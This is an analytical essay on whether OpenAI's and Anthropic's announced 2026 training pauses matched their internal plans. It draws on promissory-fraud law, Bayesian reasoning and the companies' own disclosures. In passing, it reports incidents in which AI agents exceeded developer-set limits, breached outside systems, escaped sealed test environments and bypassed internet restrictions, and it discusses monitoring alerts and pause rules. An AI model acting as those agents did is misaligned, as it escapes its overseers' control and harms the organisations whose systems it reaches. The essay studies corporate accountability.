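# Whether AI developers' announced pauses, shutdowns and restricted releases match their internal plans

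## What an announcement promises and what would count as a mismatch

Companies that build advanced AI systems sometimes announce a pause (a temporary stop to training, testing or use), a retirement (the permanent withdrawal of a model or product) or a restricted release (one that limits a model to chosen users or withholds some of its functions). In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both said they had paused or postponed parts of their training for safety reasons.

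Such statements may lead a government to delay a law or a rival developer to slow down too. Yet outsiders see the announcement and rarely the internal plan, meaning what the decision-makers intended on a given date, as shown in their memos, schedules, budgets and instructions. eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said of OpenAI's pause that outsiders always struggle to tell whether a laboratory is sincere.

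### Statement, plan and action

Suppose a company says in March that it will retire a chatbot on 1 June. Anyone can read the statement and try to open the chatbot on 2 June to see whether the company followed through. But a charge of dishonesty depends on what the managers planned in March, and outsiders do not have the files that record that plan.

A company's conduct alone doesn't show whether its announcement matched its plans. For example, a company might announce in March that it will withdraw a chatbot on a set date. If its managers meant it but changed their minds in May, the company breaks its word, but nobody lied in March. If they withdraw the chatbot on that date but already have a schedule for bringing it back in September under a new name, the company does what it said it would and still misleads its users.

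Courts have dealt with this problem for well over a century, in disputes over promises that the speaker never meant to keep. *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* (Ayres and Klass, 2004) distinguishes the obligation a person takes on by promising from the statement she also makes, in most settings, that she now intends to perform. Breaking the promise does not by itself make her a liar, because she "may have later changed her mind". But whether she intended to perform when she made the promise is a question of fact. The paper quotes an English judge, Lord Bowen, who wrote in 1885 that a person's intention is "as much a fact" as the state of his digestion.

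The evidence therefore has to show what the developer intended when it made the promise. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1958) threw out a fraud claim because the plaintiff had not alleged that the defendant already intended to break the promise when making it. The court repeated the rule that nonperformance alone cannot show such an intention. A guide in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, advises litigators to look for a conflicting plan, a promisor who lacked the means to perform, or a pattern of similar broken promises. For an AI company, a conflicting plan might be a computing schedule from the week of the announcement that still includes the supposedly paused training.

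Someone can intend to do something, intend not to do it, or be undecided. Ayres and Klass imagine a deal that gives Leona a year to either buy a plot of land from Donald for $100,000 or pay $5,000 and walk away. She has not said that she will buy. But suppose she has already decided not to, and wants only to keep the plot from a competitor for a year. Donald set his price believing he had a fair chance of a sale, so she has misled him without breaking a promise. Similarly, an AI company that says it "has no plans" to bring a model back tells the truth if its managers are undecided, but not if they have a date in mind.

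Many corporate plans are conditional, which makes a mismatch harder to identify. Managers may sincerely intend to pause a training run until their safeguards pass a test, but also intend, without saying so, to restart at once if a rival releases something better. Ayres and Klass (2006), in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, propose that courts should normally read a statement of intent to perform as a claim that performance is at least 50% likely. By that standard, the unspoken condition matters if the managers think a rival will probably do this. The proposal concerns contracts, and a company's blog post about a pause usually is not one, but the standard also works reasonably well as a measure of honesty.

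### What a company can stop

"Training" covers several activities, and a company can stop one while the others go on.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a program that adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model accurately predicts a very large body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers call one such stage of training an RL run.

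Inference is the use of a model to produce output without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question. RL requires inference because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. Stopping all inference would therefore stop RL too, but ordinary inference can continue when RL is paused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists a halt to some inference on the company's research computers separately from its pause in RL.

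An announcement can also concern who may use the finished model. In public deployment, customers reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets outside programmers' software send requests to a model on the company's machines. A company can remove a model from its app and leave it available through the API. Internal deployment is the company's use of the model in its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, and it can go on for months with a model no customer has used. Companies treat these as separate decisions. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) lists, from Anthropic alone, a delay to pretraining, a delay to the full internal deployment of a model, a hold on public releases and a 14-day wait before staff use a new model to improve its successors.

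### The parts of an announcement

An invented company, Northgate, announces on 2 March: "We have paused reinforcement learning on our most advanced models while we strengthen our safeguards. Safety research and smaller experiments continue. We expect to resume within six weeks, once we are satisfied with our progress." The announcement sounds definite, and a reader might summarise it as "Northgate has stopped training".

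| Part | Northgate's words | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Activity stopped | "reinforcement learning" | Whether pretraining and internal use go on |
| Models covered | "our most advanced models" | Which ones, and whether the next model counts |
| Exceptions | "safety research and smaller experiments" | How small is small, and who classes work as safety research |
| Start | "have paused" | The date, which could be yesterday or a month ago |
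| End | "within six weeks, once we are satisfied" | What happens if six weeks pass and the staff are not satisfied |
| Who decides | "we" | Which person or committee, and whether any outsider has a say |

The last two rows cause the most trouble. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that speed up AI research, says that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A commentary published by the National University of Singapore objected that Anthropic had answered none of those questions for the pause it was discussing, and that without exit criteria "a pause is merely a deferral". The objection seems right as far as checking goes, because if Northgate's own satisfaction is the only test, it can restart whenever it likes and nobody can show that it restarted too early.

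The exceptions also need checking. When Anthropic postponed a pretraining run in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research would continue and make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Northgate could have made commitments that outsiders might one day check. It could have said that from 2 March it would not run RL on models A and B, that the safety committee would have to approve any restart in writing, and that the company would publish a notice on the day of a restart. These commitments need not be stricter than the vague ones, but a person with access to the records could tell whether Northgate had kept them.

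### How an announcement and a plan can diverge

Northgate might do exactly what it announced and still leave readers believing something false, because they take a stop to RL for a stop to everything. The scope of the announcement (the models, activities and users it covers) is then narrower than they assume. Journalists sometimes overstate the scope. The summary line on Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), in TIME, was that OpenAI had "paused frontier training efforts", but OpenAI had named particular RL work and added that smaller-scale training was continuing. Anyone can detect this gap by reading the original text, so it is the easiest to find and probably the weakest basis for accusing a company of anything.

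An announcement can also come after the fact. The disclosure lag, the time between an event inside a company and its publication, can be longer than the event itself. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most RL had already resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed its pause in some RL work. Even if a late report is accurate, outsiders can no longer watch the pause happen, and they cannot know which other pauses, or failures to pause, the company chose to leave out.

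A developer may also end a pause without announcing it. If Northgate restarts RL after nine days, it has kept its promise to resume "within six weeks", but readers of the announcement may believe for more than a month afterward that RL is still paused.

Relabelling is harder to catch. Engineers who have a model attempt tasks and record its scores are running an evaluation, but if they use those scores to update the model's weights, they are doing reinforcement learning, whatever they call it. Similarly, a company can retire a product and offer the same model under a new name. To detect relabelling, an investigator has to examine what the staff and machines did rather than rely on the company's terms.

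When a company changes its plan after an announcement, its internal records show a plan that matched the announcement when the company made it and a different plan dated later. Its managers may owe the public an update, but they did not lie originally.

Deception requires that the people responsible had a contrary plan when they made the announcement, or knew they had no plan of the kind they described, and let the public believe otherwise. Knowledge is a separate element from falsity. Ayres and Klass complain that courts too readily assume that anyone who misstates an intention must have known the statement was false, and this warning applies even more to a company than to a single person. A press officer who hasn't been told about the restart schedule passes on a falsehood in good faith, but the executive who approved her text may have known it was false.

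### Cheap statements and costly acts

Announcing a pause takes little effort. Companies that mean it and companies that only want the credit will both publish the announcement, so it is weak evidence of which kind a company is. The technology site tbreak reported that Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release".

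A costly act is better evidence if a sincere company would accept the cost more readily than an insincere one. Leaving expensive machines idle or turning customers away might qualify. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that the choice had "real commercial consequences".

The size of the cost matters less than that difference between the two kinds of company. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would cost it almost nothing. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, answered that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers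 from capabilities to safety work, which a routine break between pretraining runs would not explain. Dearnaley's is the better kind of argument, but it relies on Anthropic's own report of the transfers. OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers is also self-reported. Such costs are just further company claims until an outsider confirms them.

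A company takes a greater risk in making a false statement when the falsehood is likely to come out. If, to use invented figures, a sham pause would bring a company $50 million in goodwill and exposure would cost it $1 billion, the sham pays only while the chance of exposure is below 5%. Where a company makes a claim can therefore matter. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is scornful about Anthropic's delay but still concludes that something really moved, because by its account the company had also mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a falsehood carries legal risk.

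### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives all this a precise form. In terms of odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under a rival explanation. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds between the two, even if the evidence seems impressive.

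An observer may learn very little about a company's sincerity from seeing it do exactly what it announced. Suppose a company announces that it is retiring a product, and an observer puts the odds at 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%) that it is sincere rather than already planning to bring the product back. The product disappears on the promised day. The observer judges that this was 95% likely if the company was sincere and 80% likely if it planned a return, since a company with such a plan would normally still take the product down first. The ratio of these likelihoods is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

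Suppose the observer had instead obtained a memo from the day of the announcement that sets out a plan for the product's return. She puts the chance of finding such a memo at 2% if the company was sincere (it might be an option paper that nobody adopted) and at 40% if a return was planned. The ratio is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05, which cuts the prior odds of sincerity from 4 to 1 to 0.2 to 1, or a probability of about 17%.

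Much of the memo's value as evidence comes from its date. A sincere company that had changed its mind might well have produced the same memo three months later. If she puts the chances of that later memo at 30% for a sincere company and 40% for an insincere one, the ratio is 0.75 and the odds that the company was sincere fall only to 3 to 1.

A search that finds nothing can also be evidence, if the investigator really had access to the files. On the figures for the same-day memo, a search would find no memo 98% of the time if the company was sincere and 60% of the time if it was not. Finding none therefore raises the odds that the company was sincere from 4 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, a bigger rise than the product's disappearance on schedule gave. If nobody has looked, the lack of a known memo is about equally likely on either explanation, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

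## The training pauses of 2026, reconstructed from the companies' later disclosures

Outsiders have not seen the memos in which OpenAI and Anthropic decided on the pauses they made public between July and October 2026, but they can compare the companies' first announcements with the dates and figures they published later. Both sets of statements come from the companies themselves, so agreement between them proves little. A later statement that makes a pause look smaller or shorter is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to make that up.

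Each pause followed incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) went beyond the limits their developers had set, in some cases reaching other organisations' computer systems. Both companies asked METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI systems, to examine some of these incidents.

| Pause | Began | Announced | Ended | End disclosed | What continued | Outside confirmation |
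|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of a long-running model | Unknown | 20 July | Several weeks before 20 July | 20 July | Unknown | None known |
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models "intended for deployment" | Probably 20 July | 18 August | Probably about 3 August | 18 August | Some RL, other research, product work | None known; METR examined the incident |
| OpenAI: its "largest planned" RL run | Unknown | 18 August | 28 August | 1 September | Smaller training runs and evaluations | None known |
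| Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations | Reportedly 23 July | 31 August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Anthropic: RL in some training environments | Unknown, after the late-July incidents | 31 August | Mostly over by 31 August | 31 August | Other RL | None known; METR was to review the incidents |
| OpenAI: tool-using work on its "most capable models" | 20 September for one run, by 25 September for the rest | By 25 September | 1 October | 23 October | Probably customers' use of released models | None known |

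### OpenAI's stoppages in July and August

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a pause that had already ended. A limited group of staff had been using a model that could work unattended for very long periods. The company saw it behave in ways that earlier tests had missed, withdrew access, added safeguards and then restored limited access, which it said had happened "several weeks ago". It gave no start or end date, so an outsider cannot tell whether the pause lasted a few days or a couple of months.

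OpenAI apparently began another stoppage on the day it published that account, but did not announce it for 29 days. The evidence for the date is in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's 6 September post on how much AI agents were speeding up its research. OpenAI wrote that on 20 July it temporarily shut down the container service used for training, which gives each training task its own isolated computing environment, and then restored it with many more restrictions. The computing power used for RL fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the restrictions.

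On 18 August, OpenAI announced a "two-week pause" in some RL, but it didn't give the dates of the pause in that post or the September one. If the pause began with the shutdown, it ended around 3 August, 15 days before the announcement. At the latest, it could have run from 4 to 18 August, because the announcement described it in the past tense. The earlier dates seem much more likely.

Some of the coverage described the pause as ongoing when it had already ended. tbreak, relaying the BBC, reported that OpenAI "is pausing" this training while it expands its monitoring and safety checks. A reader would have expected the two-week pause to end around 1 September. On 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back a different piece of training, its largest planned RL run.

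OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and disclosed the restart four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the company's next flagship model, released on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. The post also included details that the August announcement had left out. OpenAI had held back several larger RL runs, which were for future versions of Astra, so the hold need not have delayed the version released in September. The company was also still holding back some smaller experimental runs, which could make it look either unready for a launch or careful.

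The two posts describe the big run differently. The August post describes a "planned" run that remained "on hold", which suggests that engineers had not begun it. The September post describes a run that OpenAI had "restarted" after it was "previously paused". The company may have interrupted a run in progress, or it may have postponed one and used the word "restarted" loosely. Outsiders cannot tell which it did, though the two would have different consequences.

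OpenAI could have announced its two-week RL pause sooner. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its internal safety policy, and told reporters the same day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The RL pause had probably ended by then, but OpenAI did not announce it for another 11 days.

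### Anthropic's pause and the order of events

Anthropic disclosed its own slowdown on 31 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models "for several weeks" after two incidents came to light in late July. The pause applied to reinforcement learning in certain higher-risk environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks), and most of that training had resumed before the announcement. Anthropic had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations, reportedly from 23 July, 39 days before the disclosure.

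During those 39 days, on Friday 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had written. OpenAI announced its own pause the following Tuesday. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described the two leading laboratories as publicly diverging, with OpenAI slowing down and Anthropic insisting that it did not need to.

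The later disclosure makes that contrast look wrong. If the 23 July date is right, Anthropic had halted evaluations three weeks before it said that no pause was required, and it may well have paused some RL by then too. OpenAI did stop first, but by about three days rather than several weeks.

Anthropic's statement of 14 August may have been true, since it was conditional and concerned a pause on whole models, whereas the company had stopped using some of the settings in which it trained them. But it would have led readers to believe that Anthropic was carrying on as normal. People mostly suspect companies of doing less than they announce, but here a company seems to have been doing more. This discrepancy matters too, because a government trying to judge whether one developer can slow down without its rival racing ahead would have wanted to know in August that both had slowed at nearly the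 same time.

Nolan also reported that Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. If true, this measure took longer and is harder to fake. It began months before the incidents became public, so it cannot have been a response to the publicity. But the company could easily have had commercial reasons, since customers also want secure products.

### The September pause and the "11 days"

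On 20 September, a further incident led OpenAI to stop one training run. The company said it "subsequently decided" to pause other work on its most capable models, according to an Indian news agency report in Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune reported that the restart came "11 days" after the pause began.

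The 11-day figure counts from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped a single run, to 1 October, but the wider pause began later. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, placed the decision to halt development only hours after a separate disclosure on Friday 25 September. If that is right, the wider pause lasted about six days. The Associated Press may have been dating the announcement rather than the decision, in which case the pause lasted between six and 11 days.

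If the wider pause began on the 25th, OpenAI let other runs on its most capable models continue for up to five days after learning that one of its containment assumptions was wrong.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* put the incident on 2 September, which does not fit either account. That date would make the gap before the restart 29 days, not OpenAI's 11, and is most likely a typo for 20 September.

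The restart took far longer to reach the public than the stop had. OpenAI announced it on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither that report nor The Tribune's mentions an earlier notice, and both treat the restart as news. Unless OpenAI had announced it earlier somewhere less visible, anyone relying on the company's statements would have thought the wider pause was in force for the 28 days from 25 September to 23 October, when it was in force for about six of them.

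OpenAI had not promised to announce a restart, so it broke no commitment. It had said that before resuming it would confirm it had closed the gap and then do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses), and by its later account it did both. Its testers found several weaknesses, some previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company reported that it repaired them or tightened its controls before training resumed. It also conceded that agents in these tests had escaped their sealed environments, an admission that a company trying to reassure people would have no reason to invent.

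But OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. On 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published the results of a separate pilot review. They had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. Their review took place earlier in 2026, before the September repairs, so it could not have confirmed them.

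The September incident was also an early test of a rule that OpenAI had announced with its August pause. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the monitoring system's most serious kind of alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In September the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, five times the limit. The rule may not have applied to this alert, since OpenAI did not disclose how serious the system had rated it. Even so, the delay is more consistent with a company that had not yet learned to carry out its new procedure than with one that had invented the procedure for show, which would have had little reason to disclose the delay.

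OpenAI also said that it would never resume training the model, although the training had been correctly penalising the behaviour. Abandoning a model that might have been salvageable is costly, at least if the run was far advanced, but OpenAI did not say how far it had progressed.

### What the wording covered

The August pause applied to RL "on our latest models intended for deployment". That wording does not cover pretraining, older models, or models that OpenAI builds only for its own research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

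Even RL on Astra did not stop completely. In its September posts, OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause had included "certain training for Astra", and that most of the Astra-related RL experiments between 20 July and 6 August, measured by share of processors used, were meant to test new safety and security measures. A large minority could therefore have had some other purpose. Those experiments may have fallen outside the two weeks, or OpenAI may not have counted them as work on a model intended for deployment. In either case the written announcement would still be accurate, but only because it was worded so narrowly.

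An OpenAI spokesperson described a broader pause, telling Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", the AI company whose systems OpenAI's agents had breached in July. Five days later OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". The spokesperson was probably speaking loosely, and a great deal of work did stop for a short period after 20 July. Still, of OpenAI's statements in these months, this one most clearly went beyond what the company's own written account supports.

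OpenAI's figures for August show how little a restriction on one model can slow a company's training as a whole. In the week after 7 August, when the company imposed tighter security on Astra, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the RL work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, and that made up for about 85% of the fall. It follows that the other models together had been using nearly three times as much computing as Astra beforehand:

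0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2 ≈ 2.9

The total therefore fell by only about 2%. OpenAI also concluded that researchers had found other uses for the machines they could no longer use on Astra. By contrast, the shutdown on 20 July sharply reduced RL computing, because it paused a shared service and so affected nearly everyone.

The September wording was broader but harder to interpret. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The phrase "with tool-use" might apply only to inference, which would mean that all training of those models stopped. It might also apply to the whole list, in which case pretraining could have continued, since it doesn't normally involve tools. Business Standard took the first reading and reported a halt to "all training". When the pause ended, OpenAI spoke of resuming RL training and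 internal inference and did not mention pretraining. That fits the second reading somewhat better, though the company may have named only the activities it thought readers cared about.

"Most capable models" is also ambiguous. Read literally, the phrase would cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had described on 3 September as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Customers used it with tools, so a literal pause would have meant switching off part of a product they had just received. OpenAI later referred to "internal inference", which suggests that it meant the pause to apply only inside the company.

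On that reading, the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, during the pause would not have broken the pause's terms if staff had already finished training and testing the model. The release would still have looked odd if OpenAI counted the model among its most capable, because customers could then have used it with tools while the company's own researchers could not.

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and Reuters passed the report on. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do. A company that cared only about the credit would usually announce such a decision itself, so the news coming from a newspaper is mild evidence that OpenAI's concern was real. It is only mild because companies also brief newspapers deliberately to make a story look like a discovery.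 The decision concerned release, not training, and according to the agencies' reports, OpenAI did not say in its restart notice of 23 October whether the training that had resumed included work on that model.

### Why the companies paused

OpenAI said it took its August measures because of the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. Yet Forlini reported that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both statements can be true if OpenAI had been preparing the safeguards for some time and the incident only made them urgent. The dates suggest that the incident caused the pause itself. OpenAI shut down its training service on 20 July, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, and did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 7 August. That conclusion can explain the restrictions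 on Astra, which OpenAI's safety policy called for, but not a pause that began in July.

The dates also weaken some popular explanations for OpenAI's pause. TechSpot noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies around 10 August that the Senate might act against them if they did not slow down, but the two-week pause was probably over by then. According to Nolan, others in the industry credited an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way of slowing development. The signatories were reacting to the summer's incidents, so their letter may also have come too late to prompt the pause. Such pressure is a poor explanation for what OpenAI did in July, though it could well explain why the company told the public about it on 18 August.

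Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took the announcement as a good sign. She argued that pacing means laboratories give themselves "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety, by choice or because they have to, rather than waiting for a fixed period. If OpenAI was doing this, its pauses should have varied in length, each ending when particular work was complete. The record fits fairly well. OpenAI held its largest run until new security requirements were in place, long after the first two weeks had passed, and ended the September pause after a round of testing and repairs. A pause of exactly two weeks does sound more like a length set in advance than the result of a test, though OpenAI may have rounded the figure.

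Some online commenters suspected a financial motive. They argued that OpenAI's growth had disappointed investors, and that a safety pause gave the company an excuse investors would forgive more readily than incompetence. Others replied that a pause in July or August could not explain earlier results, and that stopping the training of future models does not affect current sales, which come from models already on the market.

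A financial motive cannot be ruled out as one among several, but it fits the evidence badly as the main one. A company looking for an excuse would want its pause to seem expensive, and OpenAI did stress the "great cost and delays" of its new security work. But in September it volunteered figures showing that other work had absorbed most of the computing withheld from Astra, which would ruin the excuse for any investor who read them. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, also thought that a listed company making the same move would probably have faced a strong market reaction, presumably a fall in its share price. If he is right, a pause is a strange way to calm investors.

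Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing models that do not act as their makers intend. He added that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior people had recently left the company, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics.

A pause meant to keep researchers from leaving has to be real, at least in the parts of the company where they work. Unlike the public, researchers whose experiments depend on the training service know whether it is running. A sham pause would not persuade them to stay, and would give them another reason to leave and say why. Freedman's explanation therefore makes it likely that OpenAI stopped what it said it stopped, even if safety was only part of the reason. It gives less assurance about how long a pause will last, which Freedman expected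 to depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for a company to verify its models' behaviour from the inside.

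## Promises to pause under stated conditions, and how often they are kept

Well before 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both written down the circumstances in which they would stop developing a model. Conditional pledges like these are useful to outsiders because companies make them before knowing what they will have to give up to keep them.

Northgate, the invented company, might promise: "If one of our models can break into a well-defended bank without human help, we will stop training it until we can contain it." The threshold is the ability to break into the bank. Northgate also needs a test for that ability and a required response, in this case stopping training until it can contain the model. Almost every such policy also has a clause that lets the company amend it.

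Northgate could weaken the pledge by setting the threshold so high that no model reaches it, running an easy test, interpreting "stop training" narrowly, or rewriting the policy the week before the test.

### OpenAI's rule for the most dangerous models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's first policy on catastrophic risks. Staff were to rate each model from low to critical in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, once without safeguards and once with them. If a model was still rated critical with safeguards, OpenAI could develop it further only to make it safer.

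OpenAI included a worked example that resembles what happened in 2026. Staff forecast that a model will reach the critical level in hacking within six months, once its training is finished. The chief executive agrees, and the company pauses training months before the expected danger, until safeguards are in place. An outside auditor, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, then checks the safeguards before any training that would take the model to the critical level.

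The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level in hacking, until the company has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level. Read literally, the rule lets OpenAI resume development once it has written these down, even if it hasn't built the safeguards. Another passage is stricter about safeguards, requiring ones that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but it doesn't mention a halt. The document sets out detailed standards for High, the next level down, but none for Critical.

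| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect on the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level in hacking | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | "All software projects" becomes "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to trigger |
| Critical level in AI research | Can do AI research fully autonomously | Outperforms human researchers, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time for several months | Probably harder to trigger |
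| Persuasion | Critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their interests | No longer covered | Removed |
| Models that copy themselves | Critical if a model could survive and replicate unaided, or escape with its own weights | A subject for further research | No halt attached |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors will check the ratings | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Weaker |
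| Rivals' conduct | No exception | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them | Weaker |

Not all of these changes favoured OpenAI. The 2025 wording on hacking made it harder for the company to argue that a model fell short of the Critical level, because a model could become extremely dangerous without being able to break into every piece of software. Still, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's commentary on the second version, described the new Critical level in hacking as "extremely high". Less than 17 months after adopting that wording, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level.

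OpenAI's removal of persuasion attracted more attention at the time. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or deal with it through its guidelines on developing and using models. Such guidelines may well reduce the harm, but OpenAI no longer had a stated level of persuasive ability at which it would restrict a model's development.

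### What OpenAI did about Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. The clause ordering a halt applies to models that have this level of ability, and OpenAI had not yet established that Astra did. But OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written mainly to meet legal requirements, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, the clause applied to Astra from that night.

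OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities involving the model until they met its new security controls, while allowing those that already did to continue. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation was running under the new rules, but "a significant number" of workloads remained paused. OpenAI's RL computing figures for the week after 7 August also show a deep cut in Astra work rather than a halt.

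In the first news report, Axios wrote that OpenAI would slow down development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework actually called for a halt, but readers who had not looked it up would have had no reason to suspect this.

Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends on when it specified its standards for Critical models. If it had done so by the morning of 7 August, the pledge, read literally, no longer required a halt, and OpenAI only had to pause work that fell short of the standards. This is possible, because its engineers had been tightening security since the Hugging Face incident in July. But OpenAI said on 7 August that it was still implementing the controls, and its public framework contained no Critical standard to compare them with.

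An ordinary reader of "halt further development" would have expected OpenAI to do more than it did. But it is hard to call this a broken promise, because OpenAI had written the clause so that it could end a halt by specifying its own standards. If the company wanted to be held to a firmer commitment, it could have published those standards in 2025, or at least on the day it announced the pause.

OpenAI took more care in testing Astra than in responding to the results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model develops attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had known about. In separate tests by experts, it broke out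 of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, although it could have argued that these examples do not amount to "many" critical systems. This is decent evidence that it did not misapply the test to avoid a pause.

The warning came much later than envisaged in the 2023 policy. OpenAI based its August conclusion on evaluations run "over the past few days" on a model it already had, and it strengthened many of its controls afterwards. It had done better with biology, describing its preparations in June 2025 while its models were still approaching the High level. OpenAI may have privately forecast Astra's hacking ability months earlier. If so, it did not use the time well, given how much Astra work failed to meet the new controls.

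OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and announced in the same post that the model's safeguards were good enough for release, 25 days after it first made its concern public. Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leaders assesses the safeguards and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Proposed amendments to the framework go through the same process, so the people who decide whether OpenAI has met its conditions can also change those conditions.

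### The promised rewrite

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before it had any model at the Critical level. The company had not promised this update, and it did not make it in time. On 18 August 2026, when Astra had possibly reached the Critical level, OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the words "Preparedness Framework" in its post still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

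No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes new practices. They include safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) and a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point for shared industry standards.

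OpenAI may therefore have been working under stricter rules for months. But a blog post about current practice is a weaker commitment than a policy that states what the company will do at a given threshold. Until OpenAI publishes a new version of the policy, outsiders have only the 2025 text for determining when the company must stop.

### Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal

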